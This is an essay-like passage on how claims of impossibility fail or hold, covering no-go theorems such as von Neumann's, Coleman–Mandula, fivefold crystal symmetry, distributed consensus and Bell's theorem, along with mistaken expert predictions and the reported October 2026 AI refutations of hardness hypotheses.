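Einstein said in 1920 that one could call space an aether, since general relativity gives it physical properties, as long as nobody thinks of it as something that moves. Using the word in this sense could not bring back the question of how fast the Earth travels through the aether.

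The result for phlogiston is more mixed. Oxygen explains why wood gets lighter and metals get heavier when they burn, since wood turns mostly into gases while a metal turns into a solid calx. It also explains why Stahl's account worked so well. Charcoal restores a metal by taking oxygen away, whereas Stahl thought it gave phlogiston back. Ball therefore calls Stahl's theory the "mirror image" of Lavoisier's. The question of what phlogiston weighs no longer arises. But when chemists gave up phlogiston, they also gave up their explanation of why metals are alike. They set that question aside for about a century and had no new explanation until after the discovery of the electron in 1897.

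The standard has to be met separately for each thing the vital force was supposed to do. Enzymes explain fermentation. They also explain why life had seemed to need a force of its own, because they carry out reactions at body temperature that chemists needed strong heat or acids to produce. Copied genes and signals between cells explain Driesch's larvae. Biologists still do not know how life first formed from non-living matter, but they now treat this as a question about which chemical reactions took place and in what order.

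## No-go theorems whose assumptions were later dropped

Physicists stopped asking how fast the Earth moves through the aether because the question rested on a false premise. A no-go theorem can also rest on a false premise. It shows that assumptions A, B and C together rule out X, but not that those assumptions are true. If one of them is false, X may be possible.

Impossibility proofs in geometry rest on rules that people set, so a geometer who marks the ruler knows which rule has changed. In physics, the assumptions are claims about nature, and some may go unstated. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, separates the physical assumptions, such as conservation of energy, from the mathematical structures that represent them and from the framework, such as a particular theory, in which the theorem is proved. Physicists and philosophers argue mostly about the physical assumptions, but Dardashti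 thinks the mathematical structures deserve more scrutiny, because experiments can do little to confirm that a particular structure is right.

### Von Neumann's argument against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Hidden variables would be further facts about a particle that determine each result, so the probabilities would only reflect our ignorance of them. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out hidden variables, and many physicists considered the matter settled for the next thirty years.

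The proof assumes that for any two measurable quantities R and S, the average of R + S is the average of R plus the average of S, even if no experiment can measure R and S together. Every ordinary quantum state obeys this rule, but von Neumann also applied it to hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result. In such a state the average of a quantity is its value, so the values themselves would have to add up.

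In quantum mechanics, the result of measuring the sum of two quantities need not equal the sum of the results from measuring each one. Electron spin is an example. In suitable units, measuring the spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let X and Z be the spins along two perpendicular directions. Then X + Z is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring it gives √2 or −√2. But adding a result for X to a result for Z gives 2, 0 or −2.

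In 1935 the German philosopher Grete Hermann objected that the addition rule is not self-evident for quantities that cannot be measured together. The rule holds for a whole collection of particles in the same quantum state but need not hold for a smaller group picked out by some new feature. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored her criticism for nearly thirty years.

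In 1952 David Bohm published a working theory with hidden variables. Its particles always have definite positions, and the quantum wave guides them. In one dimension, a particle of mass m has velocity (ħ/m) Im(ψ′/ψ), where ψ is the wave, ψ′ is its slope and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If the particles' positions follow the usual quantum probabilities at the start, they continue to do so, and the theory makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Measuring a spin means seeing whether a magnet deflects the particle up or down, which depends on where the particle started.

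Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, explained why von Neumann's proof does not exclude hidden-variable theories. Measuring the sum of two spin components, X + Z, requires a magnet at a third angle, so its result need not be the sum of the results for X and Z, although the averages must add up.

Bell supported this with a small model of a single spin. Suppose the particle's spin points along Z, and let its hidden variable be a number λ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −½ and ½. For a direction at an angle θ of up to 90 degrees from Z, the result is +1 if λ is greater than −½ cos θ, and −1 otherwise. The average is then cos θ, as quantum mechanics predicts. For X, Z and the diagonal, the model gives:

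| λ | Share of cases | X | Z | Sum of the two results | Result of measuring X + Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 50% | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| −0.354 to 0 | 35.4% | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Below −0.354 | 14.6% | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Average | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns differ in every single case but have the same average.

Bell then examined a stronger argument, based on a theorem by Andrew Gleason. It applies the addition rule only to quantities that can be measured together, yet still excludes hidden variables for all but the simplest systems. But it relies on the unstated assumption that a measurement gives the same value whatever else the experimenter measures alongside it. Bell saw no reason to expect this, since the result may depend on the whole apparatus.

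Dieks (2018) argues in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* that Hermann and Bell both misread von Neumann. On this account, von Neumann excluded only theories that keep the quantum formalism, in which each physical quantity corresponds to a mathematical object called an operator. Von Neumann also wrote that it would be an exaggeration to call this the end of causality. Dieks treats the addition rule as a definition of what R + S means when R and S cannot be measured together, so the rule cannot be false.

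Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines R + S by adding the two operators. The rule about averages is then a separate claim, which can fail for hidden-variable states without changing any quantum prediction. They are right about the logic, as Bell's model shows. Dieks has a point about von Neumann's caution, although von Neumann also wrote that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for a non-statistical description to be possible. On either reading, the theorem does not rule out Bohm's theory.

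### The Coleman–Mandula theorem and supersymmetry

In the 1960s particle physicists worked with two kinds of symmetry. Space-time symmetries mean that the laws of physics stay the same if someone moves an experiment, turns it or sets it in uniform motion. Internal symmetries exchange one kind of particle for another, such as protons for neutrons, which respond almost identically to the strong nuclear force. Physicists hoped to merge the two kinds into one larger symmetry, which might have explained why neutrons are slightly heavier than protons and would have put particles with different spins into one family.

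In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five conditions, spacetime symmetries and internal symmetries can coexist but cannot mix. One condition is that only finitely many types of particle have a mass below any given value. Another is that particles scatter off each other at almost all energies.

Extra space-time symmetries would add conserved quantities, leaving colliding particles too little freedom. When two equal particles collide head-on and bounce off each other, conservation of energy and momentum determines everything except the direction in which they fly apart. If the sum of the squares of their sideways momenta were also conserved, it would be zero after the collision, as it was before, and the particles could never be deflected. *Extended supersymmetry and its applications in quantum mechanical models* (2012) notes that the theorem does not apply in one or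 two space-time dimensions, where there is no scattering angle.

Physicists later dropped an assumption that was not among the five conditions. Coleman and Mandula took for granted that symmetries form a Lie algebra, in which two small transformations A and B combine as AB − BA, the difference between applying them in one order and in the other. *Lie subalgebras of the Weyl algebra* says this restriction was "absolutely natural" in 1967, but *Flavour and Higgs physics near the Fermi scale* (2013) finds no particular physical reason for it. Mathematicians had known since the mid-1950s of graded Lie algebras, in which some pairs combine as AB + BA instead.

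Between 1971 and 1974 three groups used this structure in physics without recognising it: Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow, Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov, and Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino. Their new symmetry, now called supersymmetry, turns a particle into one whose spin differs by ½. Combining two such transformations as AB + BA can give a shift in space or time, so supersymmetry mixes with space-time in a way the theorem had seemed to forbid. Dardashti finds that none of the groups was trying to get round the theorem, and that their first papers did not mention it.

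In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius found that supersymmetry is essentially the only additional symmetry that graded Lie algebras allow. *Novel possible symmetries of S-matrix generated by ℤ₂ⁿ-graded Lie superalgebras* (2025) looks for others in more general algebras.

Physicists have built many theories on supersymmetry, including versions of string theory, but experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have found none of the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts. Dropping the assumption showed that such a symmetry is mathematically possible, but not that it exists in nature. It also turned out that physicists didn't need the symmetry to explain the masses of protons and neutrons, which differ because the two particles contain different quarks.

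### Fivefold symmetry in crystals

Crystallographers long took a crystal to be a solid whose atoms form a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. Such a pattern can look the same after a half, a third, a quarter or a sixth of a turn, but not after a fifth. For a flat pattern the proof is short, and a similar argument covers solids:

1. Since the pattern repeats, certain shifts leave it unchanged. Atoms cannot be arbitrarily close together, so one of these shifts is the shortest. Call its length d.
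2. If a fifth of a turn also leaves the pattern unchanged, then turning the shortest shift by 72 degrees gives another shift that does so. Repeating this gives five shifts of length d, which point to the corners of a regular pentagon.
3. Take two of these shifts that are 144 degrees apart, and carry out one after the other. The combined shift leaves the pattern unchanged, and its length is 2d cos 72°, or about 0.62d.
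4. This is shorter than the shortest shift, which is a contradiction.

In April 1982 Dan Shechtman sent a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots, a sign of highly ordered atoms. But the spots lay in rings of ten, which meant the alloy had the forbidden symmetry. Shechtman and three colleagues published the result in 1984.

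The proof is correct: no repeating pattern has fivefold symmetry. The mistake was to assume that only repeating patterns are ordered enough to produce sharp spots. A row of long and short gaps can be ordered without repeating. The row starts as one long gap, L, and grows by repeatedly replacing every L with LS and every S with L. This gives LS, LSL, LSLLS, LSLLSLSL and so on. The ratio of long gaps to short ones approaches (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, which is irrational. In a repeating row the ratio would be rational, so this row never repeats. Yet the rule determines every gap, and atoms spaced this way produce sharp spots.

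Roger Penrose had discovered flat tilings with this kind of order in the 1970s. Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt had been studying three-dimensional versions, which they called quasicrystals, and published an explanation of Shechtman's alloy within weeks of his paper. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography stopped requiring repetition in its definition of a crystal. Materials scientists have since made many other quasicrystals, and some manufacturers have used them in non-stick coatings for frying pans.

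### Agreement among unreliable computers

Computer scientists have deliberately dropped the assumptions of one of their no-go theorems, whereas Shechtman found a false assumption by accident. When several computers hold copies of a database, they must all agree on whether to record a transaction, even if one of them crashes. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no procedure of a certain kind can guarantee this, even if at most one machine crashes and every message to a working machine eventually arrives.

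They assumed that there is no limit on how long a message can take or a machine can pause, so nobody can tell a crashed machine from a slow one. They also assumed that the procedure is deterministic, meaning that a machine's state and the message it receives fully determine its next step. Each machine starts with 0 or 1, and all the machines that reach a decision must choose the same value. Call a situation open if either value could still win. The proof has three steps:

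1. At least one starting situation is open. If none were, we could change the starting values one machine at a time, from a situation that leads to 0 to one that leads to 1, and at some point changing a single machine's value would switch the result. But if that machine crashed at the start, the others would never learn its value, so they would decide the same way in both situations.
2. From any open situation, the network can eventually deliver any given waiting message and still leave the situation open. Otherwise the result would at some point depend on a single machine's next step. If that machine stopped just then, the others could not tell which way it had gone, but they would still have to decide.
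3. The network can therefore deliver every message in turn and keep the situation open for ever. No machine even has to crash in this endless run.

In *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, Ben-Or (1983) had already responded to an early version of the theorem by dropping determinism. In each round the machines exchange their values, and a machine that sees a majority for one value endorses it to the others. Only one value can have a majority, so all endorsements in a round agree. A machine that receives at least one endorsement adopts the endorsed value, and a machine that receives none flips a coin. A machine decides on the endorsed value if it receives more endorsements than the number of machines that may crash. Every other working machine then receives at least one endorsement, so they all hold the same value in the next round and decide on it.

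The method works as long as a majority of the machines keep running. If five machines all flip coins, they have a 1 in 16 chance of getting the same value. Aspnes points out in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* that endless runs still exist but together have probability zero. The method can be slow, because the expected number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of machines.

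Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, changed the assumption about delays instead, supposing that from some unknown moment on, messages arrive within a known time. Their procedures never let working machines disagree, however unreliable the network is, and they reach a decision once messages start arriving on time. Surviving t crashes takes 2t + 1 machines, so surviving one takes three. DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007) credits their paper with giving engineers the right tool for building systems that tolerate faults.

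The theorem still applies to practical systems. Michael notes in *Randomized Consensus* that Paxos, a widely used agreement procedure, does not guarantee progress under the theorem's assumptions. Engineers accept that it may stall while the network is unreliable. Fischer and colleagues expected such solutions, and wrote that their result showed the need for more realistic assumptions about timing and less stringent requirements.

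### Bell's theorem

In Bohm's theory, the path of one particle can depend instantly on what happens to another particle far away. Bell wondered whether every hidden-variable theory must have this feature. In a paper dated 1964, he proved that any such theory that matches quantum mechanics must have it, given some further assumptions. The simplest proof uses a later version by John Clauser and three colleagues.

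Two particles fly apart to separate detectors. One experimenter chooses to measure A or A′ on the left particle, and another chooses B or B′ on the right one. Each result is +1 or −1. Suppose that hidden variables determine all four possible results, that the result on one side does not depend on the choice on the other, and that the choices are independent of the hidden variables. Then A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′) is always 2 or −2, because one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2, so its average over many pairs lies between −2 and 2.

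Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to 2√2, or about 2.83. In 2015 a team in Delft measured 2.42 ± 0.20 using electrons 1.3 kilometres apart. The measurements were too quick for light to carry one side's choice to the other. Later experiments have exceeded the limit of 2 with much greater statistical confidence.

Giving up determinism does not help, because theories in which local causes fix only the probabilities of the results obey the same limit. Critics of the theorem have to give up something else:

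- Bohm's followers give up locality, the assumption that a distant choice has no effect on a result. They accept influences faster than light, although nobody can use them to send messages.
- Superdeterminists deny that the experimenters' choices are independent of the hidden variables. In 2018 Dominik Rauch and colleagues let light from distant quasars make the choices, so a common cause would have had to act more than 7 billion years ago.
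- Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation deny that each measurement has only one result.

Clauser and Shimony (1978) wrote that we must either abandon realism, the view that the world has definite properties whether or not anyone observes it, or dramatically revise our concept of space-time.

Bell's assumptions have much better support than von Neumann's addition rule. Bell's limit also does not depend on quantum mechanics, so even if another theory replaced quantum mechanics, the experiments would still show that at least one of his assumptions is false. However, Cuffaro (2015) argues in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* that the theorem constrains locally causal descriptions and becomes a no-go theorem only with further conditions. For example, an ordinary computer can reproduce the quantum statistics if its parts can communicate.

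### What a no-go theorem can establish

Dardashti concludes that researchers should at first read no-go theorems as "go theorems", which show which assumptions they might change to reach their goal. In 1981, for instance, Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that simulations on a grid of points cannot reproduce particles such as neutrinos, which come in only one "handedness". In 1992 David Kaplan avoided this restriction by adding an extra dimension to the grid. Dardashti considers no-go theorems excellent tools for developing theories but, at first, unreliable grounds for stopping a research programme.

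This history gives only weak support to the argument, which he says someone could make, that today's no-go theorems will be circumvented too. The four theorems discussed before Bell's were chosen because people found ways round them, and the same is true of Dardashti's further examples, so they don't show how often people circumvent no-go theorems. Estimating that would require a list of no-go theorems compiled without regard to what happened to them later. It would include the no-cloning theorem of 1982, which shows that no device can copy an unknown quantum state and which still stands.

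These cases help show which assumptions to check. Von Neumann's addition rule had support only for ordinary quantum states, crystallographers had seen only repeating crystals, and Coleman and Mandula used the standard algebra of their day. Each time, people extended a familiar assumption to cases nobody had examined. Proposed theorems about AI alignment need to be checked for assumptions of this kind.

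The value of getting around a no-go theorem depends on what people wanted. Ben-Or's coin-flipping algorithm reaches agreement with probability 1 rather than with certainty, a difference that hardly matters to someone running a database. Bohm restored definite causes to quantum mechanics, as Albert Einstein had hoped someone would, but only by letting distant particles affect each other instantly. Bell said this was the solution Einstein "would have liked least".

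## Expert claims of impossibility that proved wrong

A no-go theorem has premises that someone can check. Experts have also called things impossible without proof, relying on a rough calculation, a general principle or a long run of failures. Some of the most famous of these judgements were wrong, though the experts were often more careful than popular accounts suggest.

### Newcomb and the flying machine

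The American astronomer Simon Newcomb made a narrower claim about heavier-than-air flight in his magazine articles than the "utterly impossible" that lists of bad predictions often attribute to him. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he held that an aircraft able to carry one man would need "some new metal or some new force". In *The Outlook for the Flying Machine* (1903), he thought the twentieth century might discover such forces, but he doubted that steel, cloth and wire would be enough. He wondered whether flight, like squaring the circle, was one of the problems "with which man can never cope".

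Newcomb compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as long, wide and high as the other. The larger machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the weight. He concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The geometry is correct, but lift grows with the square of the airspeed as well as with wing area, so the larger machine can fly if it goes √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. It then needs about 1.41 times as much power per kilogram, so any limit on size depends on how much power an engine of a given weight can deliver. Builders also do not have to enlarge every part in proportion.

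Samuel Langley's aircraft showed that Newcomb's warning was partly right. Langley scaled up a successful model about fourfold, and the full-size machine fell into the Potomac River in both October and December 1903. Its engine produced 52 horsepower, compared with 12 for the Wright brothers' engine, so it did not lack power.

The Wrights concentrated on lift and control. In 1901 they tested about 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel and found that a standard figure for air pressure was about 50 per cent too high. They learned to steer by twisting the wings of gliders, and made hundreds of glides in 1902. Newcomb had also objected that a pilot who slowed down to land would plummet, but the Wrights showed in their glides that a pilot could slow down just above the ground.

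On 17 December 1903, eight weeks after Newcomb's second article, the Wrights' machine, which weighed about 340 kg with its pilot, flew for 59 seconds. Even the Wrights had misjudged how near success was. Wilbur later admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years.

### Comte and the chemistry of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could determine the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies but could never study their chemical composition. He meant planets as well as stars, because the same sentence mentions whatever might live on their surfaces, though people usually quote it as a remark about stars. He also thought we would never know the true average temperatures of the heavenly bodies.

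Comte reasoned that people can investigate the heavenly bodies only by sight, so they can never answer questions about them that visual observation cannot settle. The premise was sound for the astronomy of his day, but he wrongly assumed that light carries no information about chemistry. Joseph Fraunhofer had already mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight and seen different lines in the light of some stars, but nobody knew what the lines meant.

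In Heidelberg in 1859, two years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out how to identify elements in the Sun. A flame containing table salt gives off yellow light at the same place in the spectrum as a pair of dark lines in sunlight. When Kirchhoff passed strong sunlight through such a flame, the dark lines became darker. He concluded that sodium vapour absorbs the same colours it emits, and that the Sun's atmosphere contains sodium.

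Gustav Kirchhoff found that about 60 bright lines of iron coincided with dark lines in sunlight. If each line had an even chance of coinciding by accident, the probability of all of them doing so was 1 in 2⁶⁰, less than one in a billion billion. By 1864 William Huggins and William Allen Miller had identified several elements in stars. In 1879 Josef Stefan estimated the temperature of the Sun's surface to within a few per cent.

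### Goddard and the rocket in a vacuum

On 13 January 1920 the *New York Times* published an editorial about a paper by the physicist Robert Goddard, who had suggested that a rocket could reach the Moon. The newspaper called his rocket practicable for sending instruments high into the atmosphere, a concession that most retellings omit. But it claimed that the rocket could not gain speed beyond the air because it would have nothing to push against, and it mocked Goddard for seeming to lack the knowledge "ladled out daily in high schools".

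A rocket pushes against its own exhaust. If it throws a small mass m backwards at speed u, its remaining mass M gains a speed of mu/M in the other direction, with or without air. Goddard's paper described tests in which he had fired small rockets in a vacuum and measured their recoil. The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon.

Unlike the editorial writer, A. W. Bickerton was an expert, a retired professor of chemistry, but he made a subtler mistake in 1926. He calculated that lifting a gram of matter out of the Earth's gravity takes about 15,000 calories, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases only 1,500, and concluded that the explosive could not even lift itself. Both figures are about right, but a rocket leaves most of its fuel behind, and the fuel that burns early gives its energy to the small part that escapes. At the highest exhaust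 speed Goddard had measured, about 2.4 km per second, a rocket could reach the Earth's escape speed if it started with about 100 times its final mass, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn.

### Clarke's two kinds of failure

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, someone has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, someone handles the known facts correctly but does not allow for a decisive fact that nobody has yet discovered.

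Clarke's division between failures of nerve and failures of imagination fits two of these cases well. The critics of rockets showed a failure of nerve, because Newton's laws were enough to refute them. Comte's was a failure of imagination, since nobody in 1835 could interpret Fraunhofer's lines. Newcomb, whom Clarke accuses of a failure of nerve, is harder to place. He could have worked out that a heavier machine needs only to fly faster, but the Wrights' measurements did not exist when he first wrote, and he explicitly allowed for new discoveries.

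Clarke's first category helps someone judge a current claim, because they can check whether the conclusion follows from the facts. The second is little help, because people can recognise the missing fact only after someone finds it. A recent example comes from the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he says he "failed to imagine" AI finding the proofs themselves within five years.

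### Three hardness hypotheses

Computer scientists can seldom prove that a problem has no fast algorithm, so they adopt hardness hypotheses and derive other results from them. A hardness hypothesis is an unproved assumption that no algorithm solves a given problem faster than a stated bound. In October 2026, AI systems refuted three widely used hardness hypotheses.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition, such as "x or y or not z", involves at most three variables. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. But each three-variable condition excludes one of the eight ways to set its variables, so a search needs to try only seven, which reduces the total to about 1.91ⁿ. Better methods lower the base further, but every method before October 2026 took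 exponentially many steps in n.

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that this is unavoidable, meaning that for some c above 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Under a stronger version, SETH, the best possible base approaches 2 as the conditions are allowed to contain more variables. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) still described both hypotheses as "widely believed to hold".

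OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October. The exponent in its algorithm's running time, divided by n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. ETH is therefore false, and so is SETH, which implies it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a separate refutation found by an internal Claude model. Both companies supplied computer-checked proofs, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler one within a month.

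The other two hypotheses concern problems that ordinary computers solve easily. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The standard method sorts the list, then takes each number a in turn and looks for two others that add up to −a, starting with the smallest and the largest. If their sum is too small, it replaces the smaller number with the next one up, and if the sum is too large, it replaces the larger number with the next one down. Each search takes about n steps, so the whole method takes about n². All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the standard method takes n³ steps. Researchers had sped up both methods by small factors, but according to the hypotheses, nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3.

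An Anthropic model lowered the exponents for 3SUM and APSP to 1.9992 and 2.9995, Gasarch reports in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He also published there a draft from about two years earlier, in which he endorsed all three hypotheses, citing his own opinion and the many failed attempts to find faster algorithms. He had a further reason to believe the more famous conjecture that P differs from NP. That conjecture implies that 3-SAT has no algorithm whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, and a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in the vast class NP. He wished for a comparable theorem behind the three hypotheses but doubted that one was possible.

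### What depended on them

A typical argument from SETH starts by splitting the n variables into two halves. Each half has N = 2^(n/2) possible settings, and one can record which conditions each setting satisfies. All the conditions can be satisfied together exactly when there is a pair of settings, one from each half, such that each condition is satisfied by at least one of the two. Comparing all the pairs takes about N² = 2ⁿ steps. An algorithm that found a suitable pair in N^1.9 steps would solve the original problem in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which would contradict SETH. Computer scientists had used arguments like this to conclude that standard methods for comparing two long texts were essentially the best possible.

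Such conclusions have lost their support but may still be true, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers many of the results that rested on ETH, using a weaker hypothesis from 1990. Under that hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithm is consistent with this because it is slower than that for large n. Most of the recovered bounds are only slightly weaker than before. However, the evidence for the 1990 hypothesis is also mainly that nobody has found a faster algorithm.

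The refutations have no direct practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Even if each step of the new 3SUM method took no longer than a step of the old one, the new method would not halve the work until the list had about 2^1,250 numbers.

### The odds Ryan Williams gave

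In 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published estimated likelihoods for major open problems, including 80 per cent that P differs from NP. Fortnow objected in *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018) that the remaining 20 per cent was "nearly 20% too high". ETH implies that P differs from NP, so to be consistent Williams had to give ETH at most 80 per cent, and SETH no more than that. He therefore had to allow at least a 20 per cent chance of what happened in October 2026.

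Williams went further on SETH, saying in his slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* that he believes it is false, which he calls the minority opinion. He gave his reasons in Peterman's *MIT Complexity Theorist*, an interview from before the refutations. He said that surprisingly fast algorithms turn up all the time, while proofs that no fast algorithm exists usually confirm what people expected. He had also learned that his own intuitions about algorithms were often wrong. He also said that Impagliazzo had deliberately called SETH a hypothesis rather than a conjecture.

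Williams was right about SETH, but one correct prediction is weak evidence of whether his percentages are well calibrated. Fortnow's record is mixed too. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), he said that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. SETH was not disproved for another ten years.

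### Multiplying numbers and matrices

The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps. In 1960, Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured at a Moscow seminar that no method could do much better. Within a week, a student named Anatoly Karatsuba disproved the conjecture by finding a substantially faster method.

Karatsuba's method multiplies 23 by 47 using three products instead of four: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 7 = 21 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 7) = 55. The middle part of the answer is 55 − 8 − 21 = 26, so the total is 800 + 260 + 21 = 1,081. The method splits longer numbers in half and treats the halves the same way, so doubling the length triples the work instead of quadrupling it. The number of steps grows as n^1.585, where n is the number of digits.

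In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible time for multiplying two n-digit integers was on the order of n log n, which David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached in 2019. One of OpenAI's results of October 2026 improves on that time. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new time as n × (log n)^c, where c is about 0.9999999999999.

The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Strassen multiplied 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, which lowers the exponent to about 2.81. By 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.37. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many experts expected it to be exactly 2, but no method had achieved that by 2024.

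In October 2026 OpenAI released a method for matrix multiplication whose exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 2.25. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the method and its computer-checked proof. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 2.25. This disproves two conjectures that Henry Cohn and three colleagues stated in 2005, either of which would have given an exponent of 2. Experts had seen the exponent fall for decades and knew of no obstacle above 2. That was weak evidence that no obstacle existed, just as decades of failure to speed up 3SUM were weak evidence that a speedup was impossible.

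### Why the famous mistakes mislead

People remember claims of impossibility mainly when they turn out to be wrong, so Clarke's examples are a biased sample, as are the no-go theorems that people found ways round. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a flask at room temperature. Physicists objected that ordinary fusion of this kind should release about a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat, enough to endanger anyone nearby. They were right to doubt the claim, but collections of famous predictions rarely include their verdict.

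Fortnow made the same point in 2018 against colleagues who thought that past surprises made P = NP more plausible. He wrote that they were picking out a few results and ignoring the vast majority of theorems that had turned out as expected. He compared this to expecting a lottery ticket to win because other people's tickets had won. OpenAI's October release included both expected and surprising results. One manuscript proved that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory, which Aaronson notes hardly anyone had doubted. The release also answered a question he posed in 2007, about whether an ordinary source of yes-or-no answers can help a quantum computer carry out any operation efficiently, and most experts had expected the opposite answer.

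A single algorithm can refute a hardness hypothesis, but confirming one takes an impossibility proof, which is usually harder to find. False hypotheses therefore tend to be settled sooner than true ones, so a count of settled cases makes experts look worse than they are. Gasarch gives his own score as one out of four. He was right about the Unique Games Conjecture, the claim that a certain problem is hard even to solve approximately. OpenAI's model proved it in October. He wrote his draft before the results, which makes it better evidence than a list drawn up afterwards, but he posted it only after three of its claims had failed.

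A fairer test would fix a list of problems and record people's predictions about them in advance, then score the predictions. Williams and Fortnow have both stated their views on P versus NP, which was still open at the start of December 2026. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

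## How many listed problems end in a negative answer

A list of open problems is a fairer sample than a collection of famous mistakes, since its author usually chooses the problems before anyone has solved them. The results still depend on how one classifies the endings, and four of them need separate codes:

- "No" means that the answer to the question as written is no, or that the thing it asks for does not exist.
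- "Against expectation" means that the answer contradicts what the poser predicted or asked others to prove. It can overlap with "no".
- "Independent" means that someone has proved that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, cannot prove the statement, cannot refute it, or can do neither.
- "Ill-posed" means that the people who maintain the list consider the statement too vague or ambiguous.

A problem counts as settled only if its main question has a complete answer. The figures for Hilbert's problems are based on the Simons Foundation's status list of June 2026. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) gives the figures for the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős as of 17 October 2026. A dash means there is no count.

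| List | Problems | Settled | "No" | Against expectation | Independent | Ill-posed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert, 1900 | 23 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Garey and Johnson, 1979 | 12 | 11 | 5 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Millennium Prize, 2000 | 7 | 3 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Erdős | 1,221 | 576 | 139 | – | 12 | 11 |
| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | 372 | about 234 | at least 78 | – | – | – |

### Hilbert's 23 problems

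The Foundation marks seven of Hilbert's problems as resolved, five as resolved for some cases, seven as complicated, one as too vague and three as unresolved. One of the unresolved entries is out of date, because on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from its predicted value. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as an enormous proof of a more general statement, written entirely in the language of the proof checker Lean. Hilbert's eighth problem also includes other questions about primes, so its status changes from unresolved to resolved for some cases.

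Four of the seven resolved problems ended with a "no": the third, tenth, fourteenth and twenty-first. The third is the question about cutting up polyhedra of equal volume. (The Foundation's entry says "different volumes", which must be a slip, because cutting a solid and reassembling it never changes its volume.)

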